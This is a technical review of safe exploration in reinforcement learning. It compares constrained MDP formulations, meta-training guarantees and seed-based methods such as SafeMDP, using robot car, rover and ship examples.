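# Safe exploration by pretrained agents in a new environment, and whether training on simulated tasks reduces unsafe actions

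## Learning in a live environment after training in simulation

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm. It matters most for machines that keep learning after they leave the laboratory, such as robots and vehicles. Engineers usually train these machines in simulation first, where a crash does no damage. Many use a range of simulated versions of the same job, a practice called meta-training, so that the machine adapts quickly to a new version. Meta-training can speed up later learning, but it is less clear whether it also makes the machine's first attempts in the real world safer.

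*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes a small remote-controlled race car trained in simulation to park at a marked spot as quickly as possible. It parked well in simulation, but the real car often overshot because tyre friction and drifting are hard to model, and it drove as if it were still on the simulated floor.

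An obvious remedy is to vary the simulator's physics so that the car practises under many conditions. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a similar car. The car stayed within its safety limit in simulation, but on the real floor it exceeded the limit by a wide margin and often overshot. A fixed way of driving also has to work on every floor, and a braking point that is right for carpet is too late for polished concrete. To drive well on a particular floor, the car has to learn how that floor behaves, and it can do so only by driving on it, braking a little later or taking a bend a little faster to see whether the tyres hold. Some of these trials will go wrong, and the car cannot predict which ones.

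Real-world trials can improve safety as well as speed. In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020) refined a simulation-trained policy for a miniature race car using three hours of real driving data. Afterward, the car committed half as many track violations. This result does not include violations during the three hours of driving.

### Reward, policy and exploration

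Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its surroundings, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a numerical reward $r_t$. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) had an agent drive a race car to a goal behind three tyres. The reward at each step was how much closer the car had moved to the goal, plus a bonus when it was near the goal, minus a small penalty for hard or jerky steering and throttle use.

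A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position to a cut-off. For the parking car an episode lasted 250 steps, about four seconds at 60 steps a second, and then a person put the car back at the start. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

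$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything chance might do while the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value.

Because the agent does not know in advance how the environment will respond, it has to divide its steps between exploitation (taking the action that looks best on present evidence) and exploration (trying something else to learn what happens). In a simple method called epsilon-greedy, the agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability. A bad random action loses a few points in a video game, but it can wreck a car moving at speed on a real floor.

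### Cost, budget and price

Danger is awkward to express through reward alone. A designer could subtract points for each crash, but would have to guess how many metres of progress a crash is worth. If the guess were too low, training would favour a fast route with crashes. In the usual model, a separate number, cost, records how unsafe each step was. In the experiment by Wendl and colleagues, the car incurred a cost of 1 for every step outside the arena and a cost equal to its kinetic energy whenever it hit a tyre, so faster collisions counted for more.

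A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts the two numbers together. The agent seeks

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $d$ is the safety budget. A policy that satisfies the inequality in a given environment is feasible there. The amount by which its expected cost falls short of $d$ is its safety margin. The same policy can be feasible on carpet and infeasible on concrete.

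The limit applies to the average cost across episodes. A policy that drives without incurring any cost in 99 episodes out of 100, but incurs a discounted cost of 500 in the other, has an expected cost of 5 and so meets a budget of 5. Stricter guarantees exist, and it matters which one a method offers.

Some papers, such as Ni and Kamgarpour's *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026), require a constraint value to stay at or above zero instead of requiring the expected discounted cost $J_c(\pi)$ to stay within a budget $d$. The two forms are equivalent. Replacing each cost $c_t$ with $(1-\gamma)d - c_t$ changes the expected discounted sum to $d - J_c(\pi)$, because the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This new sum is at least zero exactly when the policy is within budget.

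One common way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda \ge 0$, and the policy maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ danger is free. At $\lambda = 2$ it is worth avoiding a unit of cost whenever that sacrifices less than two units of reward. Nobody has to guess the right price, because training adjusts it alongside the policy:

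$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\},$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Suppose $d = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$. A policy with an expected cost of 14 pushes the price up by 0.4, and a policy with an expected cost of 6 brings it down by 0.4, though never below zero. If the process settles, it settles either at a price where the policy just meets the budget or at zero, where the budget does not bind.

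The penalty increases only after the policy has exceeded its safety limit. This is harmless in simulation, and As and colleagues use the procedure as one of the solvers in SPiDR, which trains entirely in a simulator. In a real environment, each time the policy exceeds the limit is an actual safety violation, so Wendl and colleagues treat the procedure as a standard solver that doesn't guarantee safety during learning.

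### Two phases with different rules

Ni and Kamgarpour model each version of a meta-trained agent's environment as a task, which is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with its own dynamics, rewards and hazards. A task distribution gives the probability of each task.

In simulation, the agent can sample any number of tasks from this distribution, and violations do no harm. It can also start from any state, try any action and observe the result. For example, a simulated car can start a metre from the wall at full speed a thousand times.

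In deployment, the agent faces one task drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones, but it does not know which. It can gather information only by running a policy from a normal starting position and observing what happens. Unlike in simulation, constraint violations now count. Ni and Kamgarpour say that an algorithm explores safely if every policy $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ that it runs in the live task is feasible there, so a good final policy does not make up for an infeasible one run earlier. The agent may lose some reward as it learns, but it tries to keep its regret small, where regret is the total shortfall in reward against the best feasible policy.

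Tasks can differ in friction, for example. Because friction varies continuously, there are infinitely many possible tasks, and no training run can include them all. The designer has to choose a range of friction to train on, and this choice affects even a policy that never adapts. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compares two walking policies on a real slippery surface. One was trained in simulation with the friction coefficient fixed at 1.0, and the other with it varied between 0.6 and 1.0. The robot fell in three of ten trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none of ten with the other, while on carpet the two policies were hard to tell apart. The sample is small enough that, if both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still have happened with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten by chance.

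### How a meta-trained agent adapts

Adaptation is any change an agent makes to its behaviour based on experience gathered during deployment. Meta-training can prepare an agent for adaptation in three main ways.

The agent can adapt by taking a few gradient steps on its policy's parameters, starting from values that meta-training chose for this purpose. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known version, MAML. If $\theta$ is the parameters and $L_i(\theta)$ is the loss in simulated task $i$, which in reinforcement learning is the negative of the expected reward, MAML takes a trial step in each task, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. It then changes $\theta$ to lower the sum of the losses $L_i(\theta_i')$. The resulting parameters may not perform well on any one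 task, but they do after a few steps on a little data from it. In *CARoL* (2025), a MAML baseline for a simulated car on a track of unknown friction takes five steps. The sum measures performance only after the trial step, but the agent has to drive before the step to collect data for it, and in deployment it does that driving in the real environment. Ordinary fine-tuning carries a further risk, which As and colleagues saw on all three of their robots. The estimates of which actions are valuable, learned in simulation, were wrong on the hardware, and frequent policy updates compounded the errors until training became unstable. Training became stable when they updated the policy only once for every 20 updates of the estimates, and in smaller steps.

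**Inferring a hidden task variable.** The designer assumes that a short list of numbers, $z$, captures what distinguishes one task from another, such as friction. During meta-training, one network learns to turn experience into a probability distribution over $z$, and the policy learns to act on the state together with what the agent believes about $z$. In PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic reinforcement learning), the agent draws a single value of $z$, acts for a while as though it were correct, then updates the distribution and draws again. VariBAD, a related method, updates the distribution at every step and gives the policy a description of the whole distribution, so the policy can act differently when the agent is unsure. This difference matters for safety because a PEARL agent that happens to draw "high friction" will drive as though friction is high before it has any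 evidence. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* that PEARL does not explicitly consider the safety of the policy an agent uses when it first encounters a new task.

An agent can also adapt while its parameters stay fixed. In in-context reinforcement learning, a network takes in the current state and a record of past states, actions and rewards, and meta-training teaches it to change its behavior as the record grows. RL², an early example, stores its history in the hidden state of a recurrent network. It has no explicit variable for the task, which makes it poor at telling tasks apart, according to *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In-context learning overlaps with hidden-variable methods. *Pay Attention to How You Drive* (Wang, Zhu and Johnson, 2023) describes an off-road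 robot car in which a transformer, a network that can handle sequences of any length, condenses everything the car has recorded into 32 numbers. A second network uses these to predict the range of ways the car might move, and a planner chooses actions based on the worst of the predicted outcomes. The car starts cautiously and speeds up as its record grows. On concrete, dirt and gravel, it completed every run without a violation, compared with 40% of runs for a baseline. The baseline had trained on a single simulated setting and could not adapt, so the result does not show how much of the difference came from varied training and how much from adaptation.

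### The problem since 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) states the safe exploration problem in a form that later work still cites. Its example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper notes that common exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. Engineers can often hard-code a safe response, for instance by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but Amodei and colleagues doubted it would work for an agent running a power grid.

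"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests, among other remedies, that agents explore as much as possible in simulation, learn about danger there, and then follow a more conservative policy in the real world. Some real-world exploration would probably still be necessary, the paper says, because simulators cannot capture complex situations perfectly.

The same paper offers some support for this plan in its discussion of side effects, where it suggests that harms may be more alike across jobs than the jobs themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture, so training on many tasks could teach an agent what to avoid even where it cannot teach the new job. However, the paper also warns that catastrophes in test environments for safe exploration may be so specific that agents merely memorise them, as when an agent learns to handle slippery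 floors but learns nothing about glass doors.

Research on meta-learning has mostly aimed to make agents learn faster. Faster learning leaves less time for accidents, but learning speed is a poor substitute for measuring accidents, and earlier experience does not reliably speed up learning. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) tested pretrained policies on a real car, on an unseen floor with 30 to 39% less friction than the four training tracks, which were also physical rather than simulated. After 15 minutes of further learning, one pretrained policy lapped in about 10.4 seconds, slightly faster than a policy trained from scratch for about 50 minutes. Another, pretrained on a fixed set of recorded data, took about 12.1 seconds, slower than both. Lap times do not measure how often the car left the track during learning.

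In 2026, Li, Tang and Azizan wrote in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* that safety was still underexplored in meta-reinforcement learning. Ni and Kamgarpour write that earlier methods with safety constraints either had no safeguards during live exploration or assumed that the agent already knew which task it faced.

Limiting the agent's cost also covers only part of what goes wrong in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration more broadly, as minimising harm from an algorithm's learning process, and discusses accidents with self-driving vehicles. US investigators attributed one of these accidents to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

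Several things within the agent have to go right, and each can fail separately. For the race car, much depends on whether its designers define safety as an average over many runs or require every run to be safe. The car's initial policy has to act before there is any live evidence. A single update towards faster driving can then push the car over its safety budget. While the car is uncertain which floor it is on, a manoeuvre that is safe on most floors may fail on this one. If the real floor is more slippery than any in the simulator, the car's estimates of danger may be wrong from the start.

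## What it means to stay safe while learning

Researchers use the word "safe" for several different guarantees. Anyone who states a guarantee for a learning agent makes four choices:

- whether to limit the expected cost over many runs, the cost of each run, or what may happen in any single state
- whether the limit must hold on average across tasks or in each task separately
- whether it covers only the final policy or every policy the agent uses along the way
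- whether it holds with certainty or with high probability

A proof can be strict on one of these and lax on another.

### Expected cost, cost per run and limits at every state

Suppose an agent has a safety budget of 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, and the only cost is 10 for entering a hazard. A run that enters the hazard once, at step 3 (counting from step 0), has a discounted cost of $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. A policy that does this in 20% of its runs and avoids the hazard in the rest has an expected cost of $0.2 \times 7.29 = 1.458$. This is under 1.5, so the policy is feasible and counts as safe, even though it enters the hazard in one run out of five.

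Discounting accounts for part of this. Without it, the same policy would have an expected cost of 2, which is over budget. Discounting also gives late accidents less weight. Entering the hazard at step 19 has a discounted cost of only about 1.35, so a policy that does this in every run is also within budget.

A stricter rule limits the cost of each run:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t \le d\Big] = 1.$$

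The 20% policy fails this test because a fifth of its runs have a cost of 7.29. To pass, an agent has to track its remaining cost budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) starts this budget at $\eta_0 = d$, updates it by $\eta_{t+1} = (\eta_t - c_t)/\gamma$, and allows only actions that cost at most $\eta_t$. Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for the discounting of later costs. After three steps with zero cost, the agent in the example has a budget of about 2.06, which is too little to enter the hazard. By step 19 it has 11.1, so even this rule allows it to enter. *Saute RL* (2022) trains policies that take the remaining budget as input along with the state.

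*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two kinds of limit in a very small environment. Each time the agent goes left, it earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and it can go right to stop. With a limit of 5 on every run, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so it always does 5 units of damage. If the limit of 5 applies only to the average, the best policy in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is also 5, but about a third of its runs do more than 5 units and about one in seven do more than 10. Both policies earn the same average reward, so the stricter limit doesn't reduce reward here, though it requires the agent to count its moves. Wachi and colleagues warn that stricter limits more often lower the reward.

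The strictest rule is that the cost $c_t$ must never exceed a threshold at any state or step, however low the agent's total cost so far. Any threshold below 10 rules out both the 20% policy and the policy that enters at step 19.

A limit on the probability of ever entering a hazard during a run falls between these. The 20% policy meets a limit of 20% but fails a limit of 5%. An expected-cost budget can enforce such a limit, because the chance of entering a hazard is never more than the expected number of steps spent in one. Keeping that expected number (without discounting) below 0.05 keeps the chance of entry below 5%. But a low chance of entry does not guarantee a low expected cost. A policy that enters a hazard in only 1% of runs but then stays there for 100 steps spends an average of one step per run in the hazard. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Towards Probabilistically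 Safe Reinforcement Learning* that requiring a robot to avoid collisions with a given probability is not equivalent to limiting its expected cumulative cost.

### Which policies the guarantee covers, and how surely

Many algorithms guarantee safety only for the policy they end up with. Wachi and colleagues sort published algorithms by whether their safety guarantee covers training, the policy after training has converged, or both. Among the algorithms they list that learn by interacting with an environment under an expected-cost budget, only DOPE has a guarantee that covers training. Among the eight they list for a fixed limit at every step, seven do. Even a strict limit may not cover training. Saute RL limits the cost of each run with probability 1, but Wachi and colleagues classify its guarantee as applying only after convergence, so an agent learning this way on a real floor could have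 any number of accidents before then.

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) uses "anytime" for the stronger property that the policy is safe whenever someone stops the learning. This is the property that matters for a live agent, because the agent has to act with each policy to gather data for the next.

Anytime guarantees usually hold with high probability, because the agent estimates each policy's cost from a limited number of runs, and an unlucky sample can make a dangerous policy look feasible. This probability is separate from the 20% in the example, which describes how often the environment leads a known policy into the hazard. A full statement accounts for both sources of uncertainty, as in "with 95% probability, every policy used has an expected cost below 1.5."

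The chance of a mistake grows with the number of updates. A 2026 analysis by Mestres and colleagues shows that if each update goes wrong with probability at most $\bar\delta$, then all $K$ updates go right with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$. With $\bar\delta = 0.001$, this lower bound is 90% for 100 updates but zero for 1,000, which guarantees nothing. The designer can make $\bar\delta$ smaller by collecting more runs before each update. Even when every update goes right, the analysis allows the policy to exceed its budget by a small amount that depends on errors in the cost estimates. To remove this overshoot, the designer has to tighten the budget by the same amount. The experiments do not test the guarantee during live learning, because the humanoid robot and small drone they used learned in simulation and then ran the finished policy.

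### Averages over tasks

Meta-training adds a choice between requiring safety on average across tasks and requiring it on each task. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) gave the first provable guarantees for meta-learning under safety constraints in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICLR in 2023. Their guarantee is about the weakest that is still useful, and it became the baseline for later work.

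In their setting, $T$ tasks arrive one after another. Each is a CMDP with its own budget $d_t$, and the agent knows when a new one begins. The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent starts task $t$ with a starting policy $\pi_{t,0}$ and a learning rate $\alpha_t$.
2. It runs a standard algorithm, CRPO, for $M$ updates. Before each update CRPO estimates the current policy's cost. If the cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the update raises reward, and otherwise it lowers cost.
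3. CRPO returns a policy $\hat\pi_t$, and the method estimates from the recorded data how often that policy visits each state.
4. The method moves the starting policy for the next task towards $\hat\pi_t$, mostly in the states that $\hat\pi_t$ visits often, and adjusts the learning rate.

The last step follows from a bound on what CRPO can do in one task. If the algorithm can evaluate policies exactly, then

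$$\mathbb{E}[J_c(\hat\pi_t)] - d_t \;\le\; \frac{2}{\alpha_t M}\,D_t + \frac{4\alpha_t c_{\max}^2 |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or cost in one step. $D_t$ measures how far the starting policy is from the task's optimal policy. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is zero when the two choose actions identically, averaged over the states the optimal policy visits. The same bound covers the optimality gap, the reward that $\hat\pi_t$ loses compared with the optimal policy. So a starting policy closer to the optimum tightens the bounds on both lost reward and excess cost, and meta-learning can improve them by choosing a good start.

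Khattar and colleagues then average over tasks. The task-averaged constraint violation is

$$\bar R_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}[J_c(\hat\pi_t)] - d_t\big),$$

and the task-averaged optimality gap is the same average for lost reward. How small they can get depends on task similarity,

$$D^{*2} = \min_{\phi}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^* \,\|\, \phi)\big],$$

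which is the average distance from the optimal policies $\pi_t^*$ to the best single starting policy $\phi$. A small $D^*$ means similar tasks. If the agent learned each optimal policy once its task was over, and if $D^*$ were known, both averages would be at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^{*2}}.$$

More updates per task shrink the whole expression, while more tasks shrink only the first term under the root. With $D^{*2} = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, going from 10 tasks to 1,000 lowers the bound by 43%. Adding any number of tasks beyond that would lower it by at most about another 3%. In practice the agent has only its own imperfect policies to learn from, and the bound for that case replaces $\log T / T$ with the larger $1/\sqrt{T}$ and adds a term for estimation errors. Another version lets the best starting policy drift as the environment changes.

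$D^*$ compares tasks by their optimal policies, not their hazards. Two rooms with the same furniture but exits on opposite sides would count as dissimilar, although a robot should avoid the same things in both. If Amodei and colleagues are right that the harms in different jobs are more alike than the jobs themselves, this measure misses much of what an agent could learn about danger in one task and apply to another.

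#### Why a good average permits a bad task

The average violation counts unspent budget as negative, so caution in one task offsets harm in another. Suppose ten tasks each have a budget of 1.5, and the agent's expected cost is 1.0 in nine of them and 6.0 in the tenth. The nine tasks contribute −0.5 each and the tenth contributes +4.5, so the average violation is zero.

The bound for a single task does not offset anything, but it is loose for unusual tasks. If the starting policy is already optimal for 99 tasks out of 100, the first term of the bound is zero for those 99 and 100 times the average for the remaining one. An agent in deployment faces one task and cannot know whether that task is the unusual one.

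The guarantee also covers only the returned policies. In the proof, the cost of $\hat\pi_t$ is an average over the updates at which the estimated cost was within tolerance. Policies that went over the limit are left out, even though the agent had to run them. The starting policy must also give every action in every state some minimum probability, because otherwise $D_t$ could be infinite. This means that if an action leads into a hazard, the starting policy will sometimes take it. That may be acceptable under an expected-cost budget, but not under a limit that applies to every run.

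#### The experiments

Khattar and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. The simplest was Frozen Lake, a 4-by-4 grid in which the agent earns 2 for reaching a goal. Each fall into a hole counts as 1 toward a limit of 0.3, or roughly three falls in ten episodes. The agent faced ten tasks. In the similar set, nine grids differed from an initial one by a single tile. In the dissimilar set, each tile's probability of being solid ice varied between 0.3 and 0.7. On the test task, the agent made 8 updates with 5 episodes each, and the researchers repeated the test ten times.

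The other environments were larger:

- Acrobot, a two-link swinging arm, had 50 tasks with different masses and centres of gravity, and a cost for swinging either link in a prohibited direction.
- Half-cheetah, a running robot, had 100 tasks with different target speeds (0.35 to 0.65 metres a second for similar tasks, 0 to 1 for dissimilar ones), and a limit on how far its head strayed from a set height.
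- Humanoid, a walking robot, had 250 tasks with different directions of travel, and a limit on how far its arms strayed from set angles.

On the dissimilar tasks, the method reached high reward and low violation faster than starting from a random policy, an average of earlier policies, or a policy copied from one earlier task. On Acrobot, the copied policy earned high reward but broke both constraints. When the tasks were similar, copying worked nearly as well as the new method on Frozen Lake and Acrobot. The humanoid results can't show the effect of task similarity, because the paper gives the same range of directions, 45 degrees to either side, for both the similar and dissimilar sets.

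These results are better evidence for the method than the bound is. For a grid with 16 states and 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, costs of at most 1 and $D_t = 1$, the bound after 8 updates allows the expected cost to exceed the budget by about 500, even with the best learning rate, although no policy there can have a discounted cost above 10. Bringing the bound down to 0.3 would take about 23 million updates. The bound shows whether similarity and experience raise or lower violations, but it isn't useful for predicting how many violations a small number of live attempts will cause. The experiments do show fast improvement on a new task, though violations can still occur in the first few updates.

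#### What later work strengthened

Later researchers sought guarantees that hold for each task rather than on average, and for every policy used during learning rather than only the returned one. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Cho and Sun (2024) guaranteed that the adapted policy meets the test task's constraints, but did not address the exploration that leads up to it. Xu and Zhu (2025) extended the guarantee to exploration, but assumed that the agent knows which task it faces. Ni and Kamgarpour dropped that assumption but kept another that Xu and Zhu had made, that some single policy stays within the budget, by a fixed margin, in every possible task.

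| Work | What it limits | Across tasks | Policies covered | How surely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Saute RL* | Cost of each run | One task | Policy after convergence | Probability 1 |
| Mestres and colleagues (2026) | Expected cost, or chance of entering a hazard | One task | Every policy | High probability, with some overshoot |
| Khattar and colleagues | Expected cost | Average over tasks | Policy returned for each task | On average, with an overshoot that shrinks |
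| Ni and Kamgarpour | Expected cost | Each task | Every policy | High probability |

### Expected-cost budgets or state-wise limits

The meta-learning guarantees above all still limit expected cost. Li and colleagues object that this is often a poor fit for real applications, because the agent can still violate safety in particular states. For example, a car that hits a pedestrian in one run out of a thousand can be well within a limit on expected cost. Li and colleagues want the constraint to hold at every state the agent visits, and they train a network to estimate the chance of staying safe given what the agent believes about its task.

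Their requirement still involves an average, because safety only has to hold with high probability over both the task distribution and the policy's behaviour. An agent that is safe 95% of the time might therefore always act unsafely in one task out of twenty.

If costs are never negative, the two formulations are also equivalent when the expected-cost budget is zero. The agent must then, with probability 1, avoid all costs, which is a limit at every state. The objection therefore applies only to budgets above zero. But a zero budget leaves no safety margin, because no policy can have an expected cost below zero, and methods such as Ni and Kamgarpour's need a positive margin to work.

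Budgets are useful because some harms add up. Each hard stop wears a car's brake pads slightly, and the total wear determines when they need replacing. A state-wise limit would have to either forbid hard braking or ignore the wear. Because the same car makes all the runs, its average wear over many runs is close to what its owner will pay for.

Ships in crowded water are a less clear-cut case. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, trained a policy on about two years of vessel tracks from the Singapore Strait, with a cost of 1 whenever the ship came within 555 metres of another vessel. Coming that close adds to the risk but doesn't mean a collision is imminent. In the busiest fifth of the scenarios, human captains spent 30% of their time that close to another ship, so a strict state-wise limit would have ruled out ordinary navigation. A budget suits these close encounters,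 though it would be unsuitable for collisions. In a simulation that replayed the other ships' real tracks, the learned policy lowered the figure to 26% and reached its destination in 88% of runs. Another method lowered it to 11% but never reached the destination.

Brahmanage and Kumar show that in a deterministic environment, an agent can guarantee that it stays within its safety budget on every run by tracking exactly how much remains. In a random environment, this can fail. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1, and its safest action leads with equal probability to a state where it can finish without using any budget or to one where it must use at least 2. If it reaches the second state, it cannot keep that run within 1. Brahmanage and Kumar's method raises the remaining budget to 2 in the second state and lowers it to 0 in the first, so the original budget holds on average. If a limit must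 hold on every run in such an environment, there may be no policy that satisfies it. The alternative is to require that the limit hold with high probability.

A designer can combine a budget for wear with a state-wise limit for collisions. The form of the limit should depend on whether later good behaviour can make up for the harm.

### Spending a budget to find hazards

An agent in an unfamiliar place may not know where the hazards are, and one way to find out is to enter a few. It is unclear whether doing so counts as safe exploration if the total harm stays within a set limit.

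Under Ni and Kamgarpour's definition, an agent can enter a hazard deliberately and still count as safe. They require only that every policy the agent runs is feasible in the live task, and the 20% policy is feasible whether it enters the hazard by accident or to map it. The designer chose the budget and presumably accepted that much harm. Searching early may also reduce the total harm, since an agent that has located a hazard can avoid it in every later run, and an agent that adapts from its own past attempts may learn to use its budget this way. However, the budget usually renews with each episode. The 20% policy has an 89% chance of entering the hazard at least once in ten episodes and will enter it about 20 times in 100, so a designer who cares about the total harm has to set a limit across all episodes.

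Others require the agent to stay within the limit at every step, even while it learns. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as the applications behind this stricter rule. A rover destroyed by driving into a crater cannot use what it learned. Wachi and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning assumes the agent can eventually get from any state back to any other, which is false after a catastrophe. They cite 2012 work by Moldovan and Abbeel that lets the agent explore only where it can be sure of returning to its safe starting state. On that view, a budget is acceptable for minor damage such as a scraped bumper, but not for a wrecked car.

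Under the strict rule that an agent must never enter a hazard, an agent with no information about which unfamiliar states are hazardous cannot leave the area it already knows. It needs some advance knowledge of danger, which might come from sensors that detect hazards at a distance, an assumption that neighbouring states are about equally dangerous, or accidents in simulation.

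## The starting policy and the first actions in a new environment

When an agent enters a new environment, all it knows about danger is contained in its starting policy. Suppose a car enters one of two buildings, and its sensors give the same readings in both. Braking late is harmless in one building but sends the car into a wall in the other. The starting policy is equally likely to brake late in either building, because the car has observed nothing that distinguishes them. A better learning rule would not change this first action, because the car has not yet collected any data in the building to learn from.

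The same holds for the whole first episode if the agent updates its policy only between episodes. Its expected cost in that episode is $J_c(\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and this doesn't depend on the update rule. An agent that adapts from memory can react after a single step, but how it reacts is part of the policy it learned in simulation. Meta-training can therefore make the earliest live attempts safer only by producing a better starting policy.

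### Growing a safe region from a seed

Methods without meta-training also need a safe start, and they usually assume one. The designer supplies a seed, which is a few states or a simple policy already known to be safe, and the agent explores outwards from there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls safe exploration "hopeless" for an agent that does not start in a safe place.

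The SafeMDP algorithm is for an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $r(s)$, and the agent must visit only states where this value is at least a threshold $h$. It can take noisy measurements of the safety value of its current state.

Two assumptions let it judge places it has not visited. One is that the safety value changes by at most $L$ per metre. The other is that the value varies smoothly enough for a Gaussian process to model it. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats values at nearby points as related, so each measurement also narrows the range of plausible values around it. The safe region then grows as follows:

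1. The agent starts with the seed $S_0$, a set of safe states among which it can move freely.
2. For each state $s'$ in the current set, the model gives a lower bound $l(s')$ on the safety value. The agent classifies another state $s$ as safe if $l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$ for some $s'$ in the set, where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between them.
3. It keeps only those new states that it can reach from the current set in one step and from which it can return through safe states.
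4. It looks for states in the enlarged set where a favourable measurement would let it add still more states, and picks the one it is most uncertain about.
5. It travels there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement, updates the model and repeats the process.

For example, if $h = 0$ and $L = 0.5$, everywhere within 2.4 metres of a place with a lower bound of 1.2 counts as safe. If the seed is empty, the second step has no $s'$ to start from, so the set stays empty.

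Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores nearly everything it could safely reach from the seed. The seed therefore also limits how much the agent can learn. For example, a safe plain beyond an impassable crater would stay unexplored.

Researchers tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using a real elevation map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a stricter limit of 25 degrees. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of a crater it could not have left. A version without the safety limit crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move, and a version that did not check for a way back quickly got stuck. Besides supplying the seed, the researchers had to use advance knowledge to tune the model's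 assumptions about how smoothly the terrain varied. They also used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires.

The seed can also be a policy, as in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017). The agent starts with a policy that can bring a system back to its goal from a small surrounding region, for example by returning a slightly tilted pendulum to upright. To enlarge the region, the method uses a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state where $v(x) \le c$, the system stays in that region and eventually settles at the goal. The agent does not know the dynamics exactly, so it requires even the highest plausible value of $v$ after the next step to be lower than the current value. Data from inside the region reduces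 the uncertainty, which lets the agent raise $c$ and improve the policy. In simulation, the method trained a neural network to balance a pendulum without letting it fall.

Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that some earlier methods relied on backup policies that were safe everywhere, without making clear how to find them. Their method only needs a policy that is safe near the goal. An engineer could design one from a rough physical model, since most such models are accurate there. Meta-training is another way to find a safe starting policy, by having the agent make its mistakes in simulation.

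### One policy for every task

An agent that does not know which task it faces needs a starting policy that is safe in all of them. Ni and Kamgarpour call this the simultaneous Slater condition. The ordinary Slater condition requires only that each task have some policy that stays within budget with room to spare, and this can be a different policy for each task. The simultaneous version requires one policy $\pi$ and one margin $\xi > 0$ such that

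$$J_c^i(\pi) \le d - \xi \quad \text{for every task } i,$$

where $J_c^i(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost in task $i$.

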